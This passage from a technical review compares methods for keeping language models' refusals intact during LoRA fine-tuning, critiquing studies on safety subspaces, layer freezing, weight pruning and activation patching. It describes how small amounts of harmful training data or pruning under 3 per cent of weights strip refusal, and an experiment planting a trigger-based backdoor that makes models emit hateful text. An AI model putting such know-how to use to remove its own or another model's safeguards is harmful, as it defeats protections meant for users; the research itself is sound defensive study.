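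Chen and colleagues repeated GOAL with five seeds and found that it significantly beat ACTOR, a competing method, on four of the five harmless sets for this model. They did not repeat the early, late or all-layer versions, so the paper's significance tests don't show whether GOAL's choice of layers is better than those.

Training all the layers didn't damage general knowledge either, so a narrower adapter had no loss to prevent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, all four versions in the main comparison scored between 46.6 and 46.8 per cent, against 46.8 for the untouched model. The narrower adapter's advantage is that it takes fewer computing resources to train, since it has about a third as many trainable parameters. This matters more for GOAL than for ordinary LoRA, because GOAL finds the refusal directions by computing a separate gradient for each harmful example, and each gradient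 grows with the number of trainable parameters.

A fairer test of whether the choice of layers matters would hold the number of trainable parameters constant. Chen and colleagues used rank 16 for the selected block, so an adapter of rank 5 or 6 across all 32 layers would be about the same size. If that adapter performed as well as the selected block, lowering the rank would save as much as choosing layers. Chen and colleagues also don't report a separate learning-rate search for each version.

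The comparison with ordinary LoRA is incomplete too, because Chen and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA only on layers 12 to 22, the same layers they selected for GOAL. Without a version trained on all the layers, the experiment doesn't test whether selecting layers would help without GOAL. A bad choice of layers could still outweigh both of GOAL's additions, since GOAL on the early layers did worse than ordinary LoRA on the selected layers on four of the five harmless sets.

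### Why the shifted block did worse

The shifted block replaces layers 12 and 13 of the selected block with layers 23 and 24 and keeps the other nine. With this change, the model gave 25 fewer answers on XSTest. This is better evidence for the layer test than the comparison with the early and late blocks, because it suggests that the exact location matters even within the middle of the model. The drop is surprisingly large for such a small shift. Training every 11-layer block with several seeds would show whether performance follows the growth in the gap.

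Layers 12 and 13 may be especially useful. As a separate check, Chen and colleagues trained a probe to find where the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones that look dangerous. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, rose from 0.61 at layer 1 to a peak of 0.86 at layer 13, then fell to 0.68 at layer 29. But layer 13 was a poor choice to train by itself, because doing so left XSTest compliance slightly below that of the untouched model.

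Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, had much more success with layer 13 of the same model. Training only that layer with their method, ACTOR, raised compliance on 150 XSTest prompts from 80 to 95.3 per cent, while safe responses to AdvBench fell only from 99.6 to 99.0 per cent. They chose it because harmful and harmless prompts formed the most distinct clusters there. ACTOR computes its loss from the layer's activations, moving those for harmless prompts slightly away from the direction of refusal and those for harmful prompts slightly towards it. GOAL's poor result with layer 13 may therefore be due to its different loss, or to the limits of a small adapter in one layer.

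Dabas and colleagues also tried layers 5 and 25, but XSTest compliance stayed at 79.9 per cent. The scores on their other tests barely moved, so the training may have been too weak at those layers to change the model. Their results for layer 13 depended heavily on a setting that controls how far to move the activations. Low values had little effect, and high values quickly damaged safety. They don't report tuning this setting separately for layers 5 and 25, so the comparison doesn't prove that layer 13 is the only one of the three that works.

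### Testing newer models

Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, is unusually cautious. Before training, it answered only 26.5 per cent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, while Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that Chen and colleagues also tested, started at 84.4 per cent. On XSTest, Qwen3-8B started at 96.0 per cent and reached 96.9 with ordinary LoRA and 98.7 with GOAL. Chen and colleagues compared blocks of layers only in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so it isn't known whether the selected block would outperform early or late layers in Qwen3-8B, Gemma-7B or Llama-2-13B-Chat.

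Repeating the comparison on newer models would also require harder prompts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting easier for leading models. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B failed to answer only about nine of the 225 prompts, so even a perfect choice of layers could gain at most about nine answers.

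## Restricting the direction of a LoRA update instead of its location

GOAL chose which layers to train and also removed certain directions from some of its gradients. Other methods rely mainly on direction, letting LoRA change many parts of the model but trying to make those changes follow or avoid chosen directions. This could help most with heads that carry both a wanted and an unwanted property, where neither freezing the head nor training it freely works well.

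### Subspaces and projections

A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can make by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. In two dimensions, a single direction gives a line through the origin. Projection splits any vector x into a part inside the subspace and a remainder perpendicular to it. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, then

part inside = UUᵀx

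remainder = x − UUᵀx

Suppose refusal depends on the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a training step would change two weights by (2, 1). The dot product of the two vectors is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of the update along the refusal direction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). Applying only the remainder changes the weights without moving them along the refusal direction.

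Some methods remove the part of a LoRA update that lies inside a safety subspace, to keep training on an unrelated task from disturbing refusal. Others keep only that part, on the theory that changes resembling safety training are safe. But a subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it, so an update that exactly reversed safety training would also lie inside the subspace, and projection would leave it unchanged.

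### SAILS: starting LoRA from safety features

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, use LoRA to teach refusal to models that haven't had safety training. Their method, SAILS, takes its directions from existing sparse autoencoders. It runs safe and unsafe responses through the model and scores each feature by

difference = |average activation on safe responses − average activation on unsafe responses|

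SAILS keeps the features with the largest differences. It finds the main directions in their decoder vectors and copies 16 of them, scaled by 0.1, into the columns of LoRA's matrix B. An adapter's output is a combination of B's columns, so it is limited to these directions at the start, but training can then change B. SAILS also restricts the update's location by adapting only the attention output matrices in four or five layers.

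The selection may be less specific than it sounds. The listed settings keep the top 30 per cent of features. If this means 30 per cent of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features, SAILS starts from nearly 5,000 decoder vectors. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions, so that many vectors could span the whole space.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for using features. Suppose safety depends on r separate concepts. Subtracting the average unsafe activation from the average safe one gives a single vector, which covers only one of the r dimensions. They prove that the error of this estimate, measured as the distance between the true and estimated projection matrices, is √(r − 1) no matter how much data one collects. With features, the error approaches zero as the autoencoder improves, provided that each concept has its own feature with little interference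 from other concepts, and that the decoder vectors are close to the concepts' true directions. The proof also assumes that safe and unsafe responses differ on average only in safety, which is hard to arrange because refusals also differ in length and tone.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem compares a method that finds one direction with one that finds r, so it doesn't show that raw activations are inadequate. DRESS, for example, found 16 style directions in each head's raw activations by decomposing the differences between individual pairs of answers instead of averaging them.

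The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model. A language model judged the answers to harmful prompts, and the capability score comes from multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Wang and colleagues caution that the capability scores in the first two rows and the last row aren't directly comparable with those in the other rows.

| Gemma-2-9B | Parameters trained | Safe answers | Capability |
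|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | None | 57.6% | 0.411 |
| Base model with a safety prompt | None | 94.2% | 0.390 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 92.2% | 0.313 |
| LoRA | 0.19% | 92.4% | 0.350 |
| DoRA (a LoRA variant) | 0.20% | 86.0% | 0.340 |
| SAILS | 0.19% | 99.6% | 0.404 |
| Google's instruction-tuned version | 100% | 98.2% | 0.570 |

On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, SAILS raised the share of safe answers by 9 and 7 percentage points over LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters, and its capability scores were slightly higher. But LoRA started with B at zero, while SAILS started with 16 perpendicular directions. Part of the gain might come from starting with any such directions. Filling B with 16 random directions of the same length would test this, but the study didn't include that control.

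Training also moved the adapter an average of 54 degrees away from its starting subspace in Gemma-2-9B. An optional penalty for leaving the subspace reduced the angle to 13 degrees. On Gemma-2-2B, the penalty lowered the share of safe answers from 96.8 to 95.2 per cent. SAILS is therefore better evidence that a good starting point helps than that restricting the direction does.

To check that the features affect behaviour, Wang and colleagues multiplied the activations of 50 of them in one layer of the original Gemma-2-2B. Multiplying by 2.5 lowered the toxicity of the model's answers to harmful prompts from 0.42 to 0.28, while multiplying by less than 1 raised it. They didn't test 50 random features for comparison, and a model can give a less toxic answer without refusing the request.

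The study doesn't test over-refusal either, and the capability tests wouldn't detect it. They might also miss incoherent answers. In one published example, a SAILS model responded to a question about smuggling drugs by asking "Who is your favorite superhero?" and then rambling. A judge can reasonably call that safe, so some of the 99.6 per cent of answers rated safe may not be clear refusals.

### Protecting refusal inside shared heads

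Mahmoud and colleagues address how to train heads that refusal also depends on, a problem PG-PEFT would face. They found that making Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful weakened its refusals, and that some heads supported both refusal and false answers. Their method lets training change these heads but tries to protect the refusal directions inside them.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the heads' outputs. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to refusals of about 200 harmful prompts, and how much to wrong answers on 500 commonsense questions. They discarded the features that mattered for both. The remaining refusal features define a subspace, and at each training step the method removes the part of the gradient g that lies inside it:

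new g = g − (projection of g onto the refusal subspace)

They tested this with rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices, trained on commonsense questions. In a second run, they added a set of harmful instructions with harmful answers, equal in size to 10 per cent of the original data. As a control, they protected 100 randomly chosen features per layer. In the table, "task" is accuracy on the commonsense questions, and the AdvBench and StrongReject columns show the percentage of harmful prompts that produced unsafe answers.

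| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Clean data: task | AdvBench | StrongReject | With harmful data: task | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 45.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 80.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 80.6 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| LoRA, random features protected | 81.9 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 82.6 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| LoRA, refusal features protected | 82.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

On clean data, LoRA did little harm, so there was little to prevent. With harmful data, protecting the refusal features removed most of the damage without reducing task performance. Protecting random features achieved about 30 per cent of the improvement on AdvBench and 62 per cent on StrongReject, so part of the benefit on this model didn't depend on finding the right features. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, almost all of the benefit did. The share of unsafe answers to StrongReject was 30.0 per cent with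 LoRA, 34.8 per cent with random features protected and 3.5 per cent with refusal features protected. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how many refusal features they protected, so the random subspaces may have been a different size from the refusal subspaces.

Performance on other tasks fell slightly. Across seven tests, the Llama model trained on clean data averaged 75.1 per cent with protection and 76.4 without it. The paper also reports a 19-point gain over plain fine-tuning without LoRA, but this figure comes from an arithmetic error. The seven scores for plain fine-tuning average 68.7 per cent, not the reported 56.2, so the gain is about 6 points.

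The protected version didn't lose truthfulness: it picked the right answer on TruthfulQA 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34.8 for the untouched model and 33.2 for LoRA. The experiment shows that refusal can survive training on an ordinary task, even with some harmful data. It didn't repeat the strong push towards truthfulness that had caused the severe trade-off, so it doesn't show whether refusal would survive that too. The study also didn't test freezing the shared heads, so it doesn't show whether limiting direction works better than limiting location.

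The optimiser can weaken this kind of protection. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so in the two-dimensional example a first gradient of (0.8, −0.6) produces a step roughly proportional to (1, −1). That step has a component of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 along the refusal direction, although the gradient had none. Projecting the final step instead of the gradient avoids this. Mahmoud and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, and their description doesn't make clear whether they projected the gradient or the final step.

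### Directions from weights and harmful prompts

Training a sparse autoencoder is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues used a billion tokens of text for theirs. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, found a cheaper source of directions in the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the base model it came from:

V = W_aligned − W_base

After ordinary LoRA training, Safe LoRA replaces a layer's update with its projection onto V's subspace if the two differ by more than a set amount. Hsu and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of layers needed this correction in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and up to 35 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

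For speed, Safe LoRA replaces the exact projection with VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Unlike a true projection, this matrix doubles when V doubles. Along each of V's main directions, it multiplies the update by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the size of V in that direction. This multiplier never exceeds σ, so where safety training changed the weights only slightly, the formula shrinks the update in every direction. The benefit might then come largely from weakening the adapter. Switching off the adapter in the same layers would be a useful control.

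*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) gets its directions from activations. It runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model and finds the strongest directions, U, in each adapted layer's output. A fixed matrix, I − UUᵀ, then removes those directions from what the adapter adds. The method finds U without comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so U may mostly contain directions that are strong for any text.

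In May 2026, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, returned to the weight difference V but replaced the all-or-nothing projection with gradual shrinking. They split each trained update into four blocks, according to whether the inputs it responds to and the outputs it writes lie inside V's main subspaces. CSULoRA leaves the block that is inside on both sides unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

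1 / (1 + E_block / (E_inside + 0.05 × E_total))

where E is squared size. If the inside block holds 40 per cent of the total and the others hold 30, 20 and 10 per cent, their multipliers are 0.60, 0.69 and 0.82. No block shrinks to less than 1/21 of its original size.

They compared the methods after training on 20,000 examples, of which 5 per cent were unsafe. "Following" is the average score on a test of how well the model follows precise instructions, and "attacks" is the percentage of AdvBench prompts that the model did not refuse, according to a phrase detector.

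| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: following | Attacks | Gemma-3-4B: following | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| SaLoRA | 81.6 | 40.6 | 85.0 | 54.6 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

CSULoRA was the only one of these methods to restore safety on both models. On Llama, it kept only 60 per cent of LoRA's gain in following instructions, so the improvement in safety may simply reflect a weaker adapter. The study does not compare CSULoRA with an adapter shrunk by one constant factor to give equal performance, which would test this explanation. It also does not test the choice of directions by shrinking the adapter outside a random subspace. The result on Gemma is harder to explain by a weaker adapter, because CSULoRA kept all of the gain there.

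The two older methods were unreliable. Safe LoRA almost fully restored safety on Gemma but did nothing for Llama. SaLoRA helped somewhat on Llama and not at all on Gemma, though it had only 64 safety examples here instead of about 300. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, SaLoRA scored about 20 per cent on five-option commonsense questions, which is no better than guessing, so those runs probably failed and are weak evidence about the method.

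### The objection that safety has no subspace of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind these methods in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the main directions of V as a candidate safety subspace, though in some tests they used the weight changes from dedicated safety tuning instead. They then trained each model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should depend on it much more than training on mathematics.

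The table shows what share of the full gain in mathematics accuracy, and of the full rise in a harmfulness score, remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. The shares are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Mathematics: V's main directions | Random directions | Harm: V's main directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
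| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two smaller models, V's main directions were about twice as effective as random ones for both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect. Llama-2-7B is a partial exception because the main directions mattered more for harm than for mathematics, but its accuracy scores are rounded too coarsely for a precise comparison.

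Their second test mixed 20 per cent harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy, with no sign that it targeted harm. Next, they measured how far the main directions of different updates overlapped. Updates from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from safety training, although safety and harmful training affect the same behaviour in opposite ways. The last test compared activations on mathematics prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those on the mathematics prompts.

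The activation test is the easiest to answer, because two groups of activations can vary along mostly the same directions and still be easy to tell apart by a small, consistent difference along one of them. Probes find such differences between plainly harmful and harmless prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace containing only safety. They name Safe LoRA and SaLoRA as methods that rely on such a subspace.

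Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace is a proxy and may include directions unrelated to safety. They can reply that a method needs only a better balance of safety and performance than the alternatives, not a pure safety subspace. They can also point out that Ponkshe and colleagues tested all-or-nothing projection after full fine-tuning, not gradual shrinking of a LoRA adapter. But neither CSULoRA nor SAILS was compared with a random subspace, so the results don't show that either method succeeded because of the particular directions it used.

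Mahmoud and colleagues have a better answer because they compared their features with random ones. Protecting the refusal features reduced unsafe answers far more than protecting random features did, and task accuracy stayed the same. If safety and learning were inseparable, protecting the refusal features should have lowered accuracy. Their features come from one model at a time and from heads already linked to refusal, so the result is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the weights contain no general safety subspace.

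### Reading the adapter after training

Another approach is to let LoRA learn its own directions and make them easy to inspect and remove afterwards. This is difficult with an ordinary adapter, because many different pairs of B and A give the same product BA, so a single column of B has no fixed meaning. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, published in October 2026, get around this by changing what happens between the two matrices:

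adapter output = (alpha/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK then keeps only the k largest of the r numbers. Each of these numbers is called a latent. A row of A determines when the latent is active, and a column of B is the vector it adds. For Gemma-2-2B, r was 64 and k was 8. One can no longer merge the adapter into the original weights, because its effect isn't a fixed matrix.

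They tested the method on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, which taught them to respond to the tag with repeated hateful text. They then searched for a small set of latents that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor, meaning that removing the set stopped the behaviour on every test prompt and keeping only that set preserved it.

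In Gemma-2-2B with adapters in nine layers, the set contained 7.4 per cent of TopKLoRA's latents, compared with 69.4 per cent for ordinary LoRA. Removing the set preserved 98 per cent of the model's gain in instruction-following, compared with 28 per cent for ordinary LoRA. Removing the same number of random latents left the backdoor intact in TopKLoRA but destroyed it in ordinary LoRA, where the set was so large that almost any random selection of that size would include important parts. With adapters in only one layer, TopKLoRA did much worse, and removing the backdoor typically left 12 per cent of the gain.

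Masiak and colleagues also chose in advance which latents would hold the backdoor. During training, they let the triggered examples update only the first few latents in each adapter, and removing those latents later eliminated the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts. A developer could try the same with examples known to be unsafe.

The search requires knowing the trigger, and the study doesn't interpret individual latents. Loss of refusal would also be harder to isolate than a backdoor, because it has no single trigger and may result from many small changes. Nobody has yet shown that TopKLoRA can find and remove the latents that make a model less safe after ordinary training for style.

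## Freezing the layers and neurons that refusal depends on

Tiwari's selective application freezes the safety-critical components outright instead of restricting the direction of an update. If "safety-critical" components are those a model needs to refuse harmful requests, rather than those that predict toxic text, this can work only if researchers can find them and if keeping their weights fixed is enough to preserve refusal. The main tests so far have frozen whole layers or individual weights, not attention heads.

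### A band of middle layers

*Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposes finding the layers that distinguish malicious requests from normal ones and freezing them during ordinary fine-tuning to keep it from weakening refusal.

They used the same kind of similarity test as GOAL and found that normal and malicious prompts diverge in the middle of the network. Baek reports that base models without safety training didn't show this pattern, which suggests that safety training created it.

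Li and colleagues set the exact boundaries by amplifying the weights in a candidate band, extending the band one layer at a time, and counting how many of about 700 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. If refusals rose, the new layer belonged in the band. If they fell, the layer had diluted the effect and was probably outside the band. The final bands were layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6 to 11 in the 18-layer Gemma-2B, and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

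Their training method, SPPFT, is full fine-tuning with the gradients of the chosen layers set to zero. When models were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions or on data that planted a backdoor, SPPFT largely preserved refusal, while full fine-tuning destroyed it. Task performance was similar. But full fine-tuning is a weak baseline. A later test on harmful data compared the published bands of layers with equally wide bands higher in each model, and the published bands were not clearly better on any of the four models. Li, Su and colleagues also failed to reproduce the stage that sets the bands' boundaries, which is another reason to doubt the exact bands.

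### Freezing individual weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, worked on a much finer scale. They call their units neurons, but each one is a single weight. They scored every weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat by

importance = |weight × gradient of the loss|

averaged over many examples. This estimates how much the model's error would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2, for instance, scores 0.1. They calculated the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then kept the weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary instructions.

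Removing less than 3 per cent of the weights in this way made the model comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent before. Skipping the subtraction and removing the weights that ranked highest for refusal, whatever their other uses, cut accuracy to about 35 per cent.

Wei and colleagues also tried the method that Tiwari plans to use, ranking attention heads by probe accuracy. More than half of the 1,024 heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 per cent accuracy, so the ranking did little to separate them. For the same loss in the model's accuracy, removing the top-ranked heads disrupted refusal less than removing the selected weights did. A safety map made from these probes would therefore be a poor guide to which parts of the model refusal depends on.

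They then froze the weights most important for refusal and fine-tuned the rest on harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 10% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 29% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
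| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing helped only when there was hardly any training, as with 10 examples. With 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the model lowered compliance by 5 points, which could be chance in a test of 100 requests. Even the improvement with 10 examples may have little to do with which weights were frozen, because the comparison didn't include freezing an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, so leaving the mechanism intact doesn't help.

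*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different remedy, RSN-Tune, which separates the safety neurons from "foundation" neurons, which the model needs to handle any request. The idea is that training on a new task changes the foundation neurons, and this weakens refusal where the two groups overlap.

All these methods also need the selected set to be reasonably stable. Li, Su and colleagues repeated three of the searches, including Wei and colleagues', with ten different sets of harmful prompts. They measured overlap as the number of units in all ten selections divided by the number in at least one. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the top 1 per cent of weights by Wei and colleagues' score had an overlap of 0.29. The overlap fell to 0.18 when Li, Su and colleagues removed weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions.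 They concluded that the methods don't reliably find a stable safety region.

The selections may be more consistent than these numbers suggest, because the overlap across all ten can be low even when they have most of their weights in common. Suppose each selection has 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten and the other 20 appear in no other selection. The overlap is then 80/(80 + 200), or 0.29. The result could therefore mean that the ten selections share most of their weights, or only about 30 in 100. Either way, a developer who freezes the weights selected with one set of prompts will miss some that would be selected with another.

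### Locating the depth where refusal returns

The evidence that safety depends on a small set of components comes mainly from experiments that restore safe behaviour. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared three 7-billion-parameter models before and after safety training and ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations had changed. As the earlier version of each model generated text, they replaced the activations of its top 20,000 neurons, about 3 to 6 per cent of the total, with those from the safety-trained version. This restored more than 90 per cent of the improvement in safety, while doing the same with randomly chosen neurons, matched in number in each layer, had no effect. However, the safety training could only rescale the activations of MLP neurons, so its effect had to be somewhere among them.

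In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026), Jungseob Lee and colleagues tested whether refusal can be protected in the same parts of a model where it can be restored. They used six open models from 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each, they had a clean version and a damaged one that had almost stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

They ran both versions on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's entire residual stream with the clean model's, then ran the damaged model's remaining layers. They repeated the replacement for every new token in the answer. They then tried the same thing at other layers.

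In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. A patch at layer 12 (counting from 0) left refusal between 0 and 5 per cent, depending on the training run. At layer 15 it was between 77 and 91 per cent, and by layer 18 it was close to the clean model's rate. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the first layer they tested where a patch produces at least half as much refusal as a patch at the final layer.

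As a control, they patched in clean activations from a different prompt. At layer 18, activations from another harmful request restored refusal to about 50 per cent, while those from a harmless request restored it to at most 7 per cent. The patch therefore carried information about the request, and didn't just trigger refusal by disrupting the model.

A clean residual stream at layer 15 contains nothing from the damaged versions of layers 0 to 15. Since the model then refused, the changes in the later layers alone weren't enough to prevent refusal. The obvious defence is to freeze every layer up to the transition depth. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 in Llama, 18 of its 32 layers, because the transition had averaged layer 17 in a separate set of runs. In the other models, they froze between half and five sixths of the layers. As a matched control, they froze the same number of layers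 at the opposite end of each model, layers 14 to 31 in Llama.

### When a few harmful examples get in by accident

A company that fine-tunes models for customers may receive data with some harmful examples that nobody noticed. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples, mostly ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the range over three training runs. Refusal and unsafe answers are shares of the responses to harmful requests. Task loss is lower, and therefore better, when the model assigns higher probability to correct answers to new ordinary instructions.

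| Harmful share of data | Layers frozen | Refusal | Unsafe answers | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | 0.92–0.96 | 0.04–0.05 | 1.94 |
| 5% | None | 0.00–0.10 | 0.78–0.94 | 1.44–1.53 |
| 5% | 0–17 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.08–0.16 | 1.52–1.56 |
| 5% | Matched control | 0.02–0.06 | 0.80–0.90 | 1.35–1.37 |
| 15% | None | 0.00–0.02 | 0.82–0.98 | 1.46–1.49 |
| 15% | 0–17 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.42–0.66 | 1.54 |
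| 15% | Matched control | 0.00–0.02 | 0.68–0.96 | 1.35–1.36 |

When 5 per cent of the training data was harmful, freezing the first 18 layers preserved most of the model's refusals and still let it learn the task. The matched control lost almost all of its refusals, so the location of the frozen layers mattered, not just their number. The frozen model also didn't become more cautious in general, since it refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 6 per cent before training.

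Freezing slowed learning a little. Going by the midpoints of the ranges, the frozen model's task loss improved about 88 per cent as much as ordinary LoRA's. Stopping ordinary LoRA at the same loss would have made the comparison exact, but it's hard to believe this would have raised refusal from almost nothing to 0.74 or more. The matched control learned the task better than ordinary LoRA did, so those two aren't equal in performance either.

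At 15 per cent harmful data, refusal fell to between 0.08 and 0.14 even with the layers frozen, and at 35 per cent it was at most 0.04. It isn't clear whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters, because every training set in these runs had 100 examples. In separate runs on harmful examples alone, freezing still protected Llama with ten examples but not with 25. If the number matters, freezing would probably fail on a set of 1,000 examples with 5 per cent harmful data, which would contain 50 harmful ones. Real fine-tuning sets are often larger than that, so these results don't show that 5 per cent is a safe level of contamination.

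The benefit also varied between models. The next table shows refusal after training on a small number of harmful examples with no ordinary data mixed in.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Layers up to the transition frozen | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
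| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

Choosing the layers by patching clearly helped in Llama, OLMo and Tulu. The advantage over the matched control was smaller in Qwen, and in Yi freezing either end of the model worked about equally well. The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, gave no usable comparison because small numbers of harmful examples didn't reliably break its refusals.

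Freezing the layers up to the transition did not preserve refusal in any of the six models when someone deliberately trained them to comply.

### Why refusal and unsafe-output scores disagreed

Freezing layers sometimes made a model's answers much less harmful without making it refuse. When 15 per cent of the data was harmful, Llama with frozen layers refused at most 14 per cent of harmful requests, but Llama Guard marked only 42 to 66 per cent of its answers as unsafe. So about a fifth to a half of the answers were neither refusals nor unsafe.

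Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot" near the start and was coherent. They examined 1,800 answers from the six models after heavier harmful training with layers frozen. About 30 per cent contained no refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama Guard, compared with 7 per cent when nothing was frozen. Only one of these 535 answers was incoherent. Two thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning, and many restated the request and then commented on it. When one model was asked for a program to steal a company's data, it repeated the request and added that this was "highly illegal and unethical".

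When the model gives a harmless answer that isn't a refusal, a refusal detector counts it as a failure and an unsafe-output classifier counts it as a success. Freezing therefore looks useless when measured with the detector and partly effective when measured with the classifier. Anyone who reports only the share of unsafe answers could conclude that freezing preserved refusal, when it instead led the model to write harmless answers that weren't refusals.

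### How the damage moves

Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on models that had stopped refusing despite the frozen layers. The table shows the transition depth without and with freezing, again as a range over training runs.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers frozen | Transition without freezing | Transition with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0–17 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 0–15 | 15 | 17 |
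| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0–16 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0–20 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0–31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 0–39 | 36–40 | 43 |

Some upward movement of the transition is inevitable, because the frozen layers are identical in the clean and damaged models and patching them changes nothing. But in Llama the transition moved ten layers beyond the frozen part, much further than it had to. When Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5, which left the original site free to change, the transition stayed at layer 15.

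Patching in the opposite direction gave consistent results. Copying the damaged Llama's activations into the clean model at layer 28 eliminated refusal, whereas copying activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the refusal rate at 78 to 85 per cent.

Training also made up for the frozen layers by changing the others more. As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama, the total weight change fell to 55 per cent of what it was without freezing, but the average change per unfrozen matrix rose to 157 per cent.

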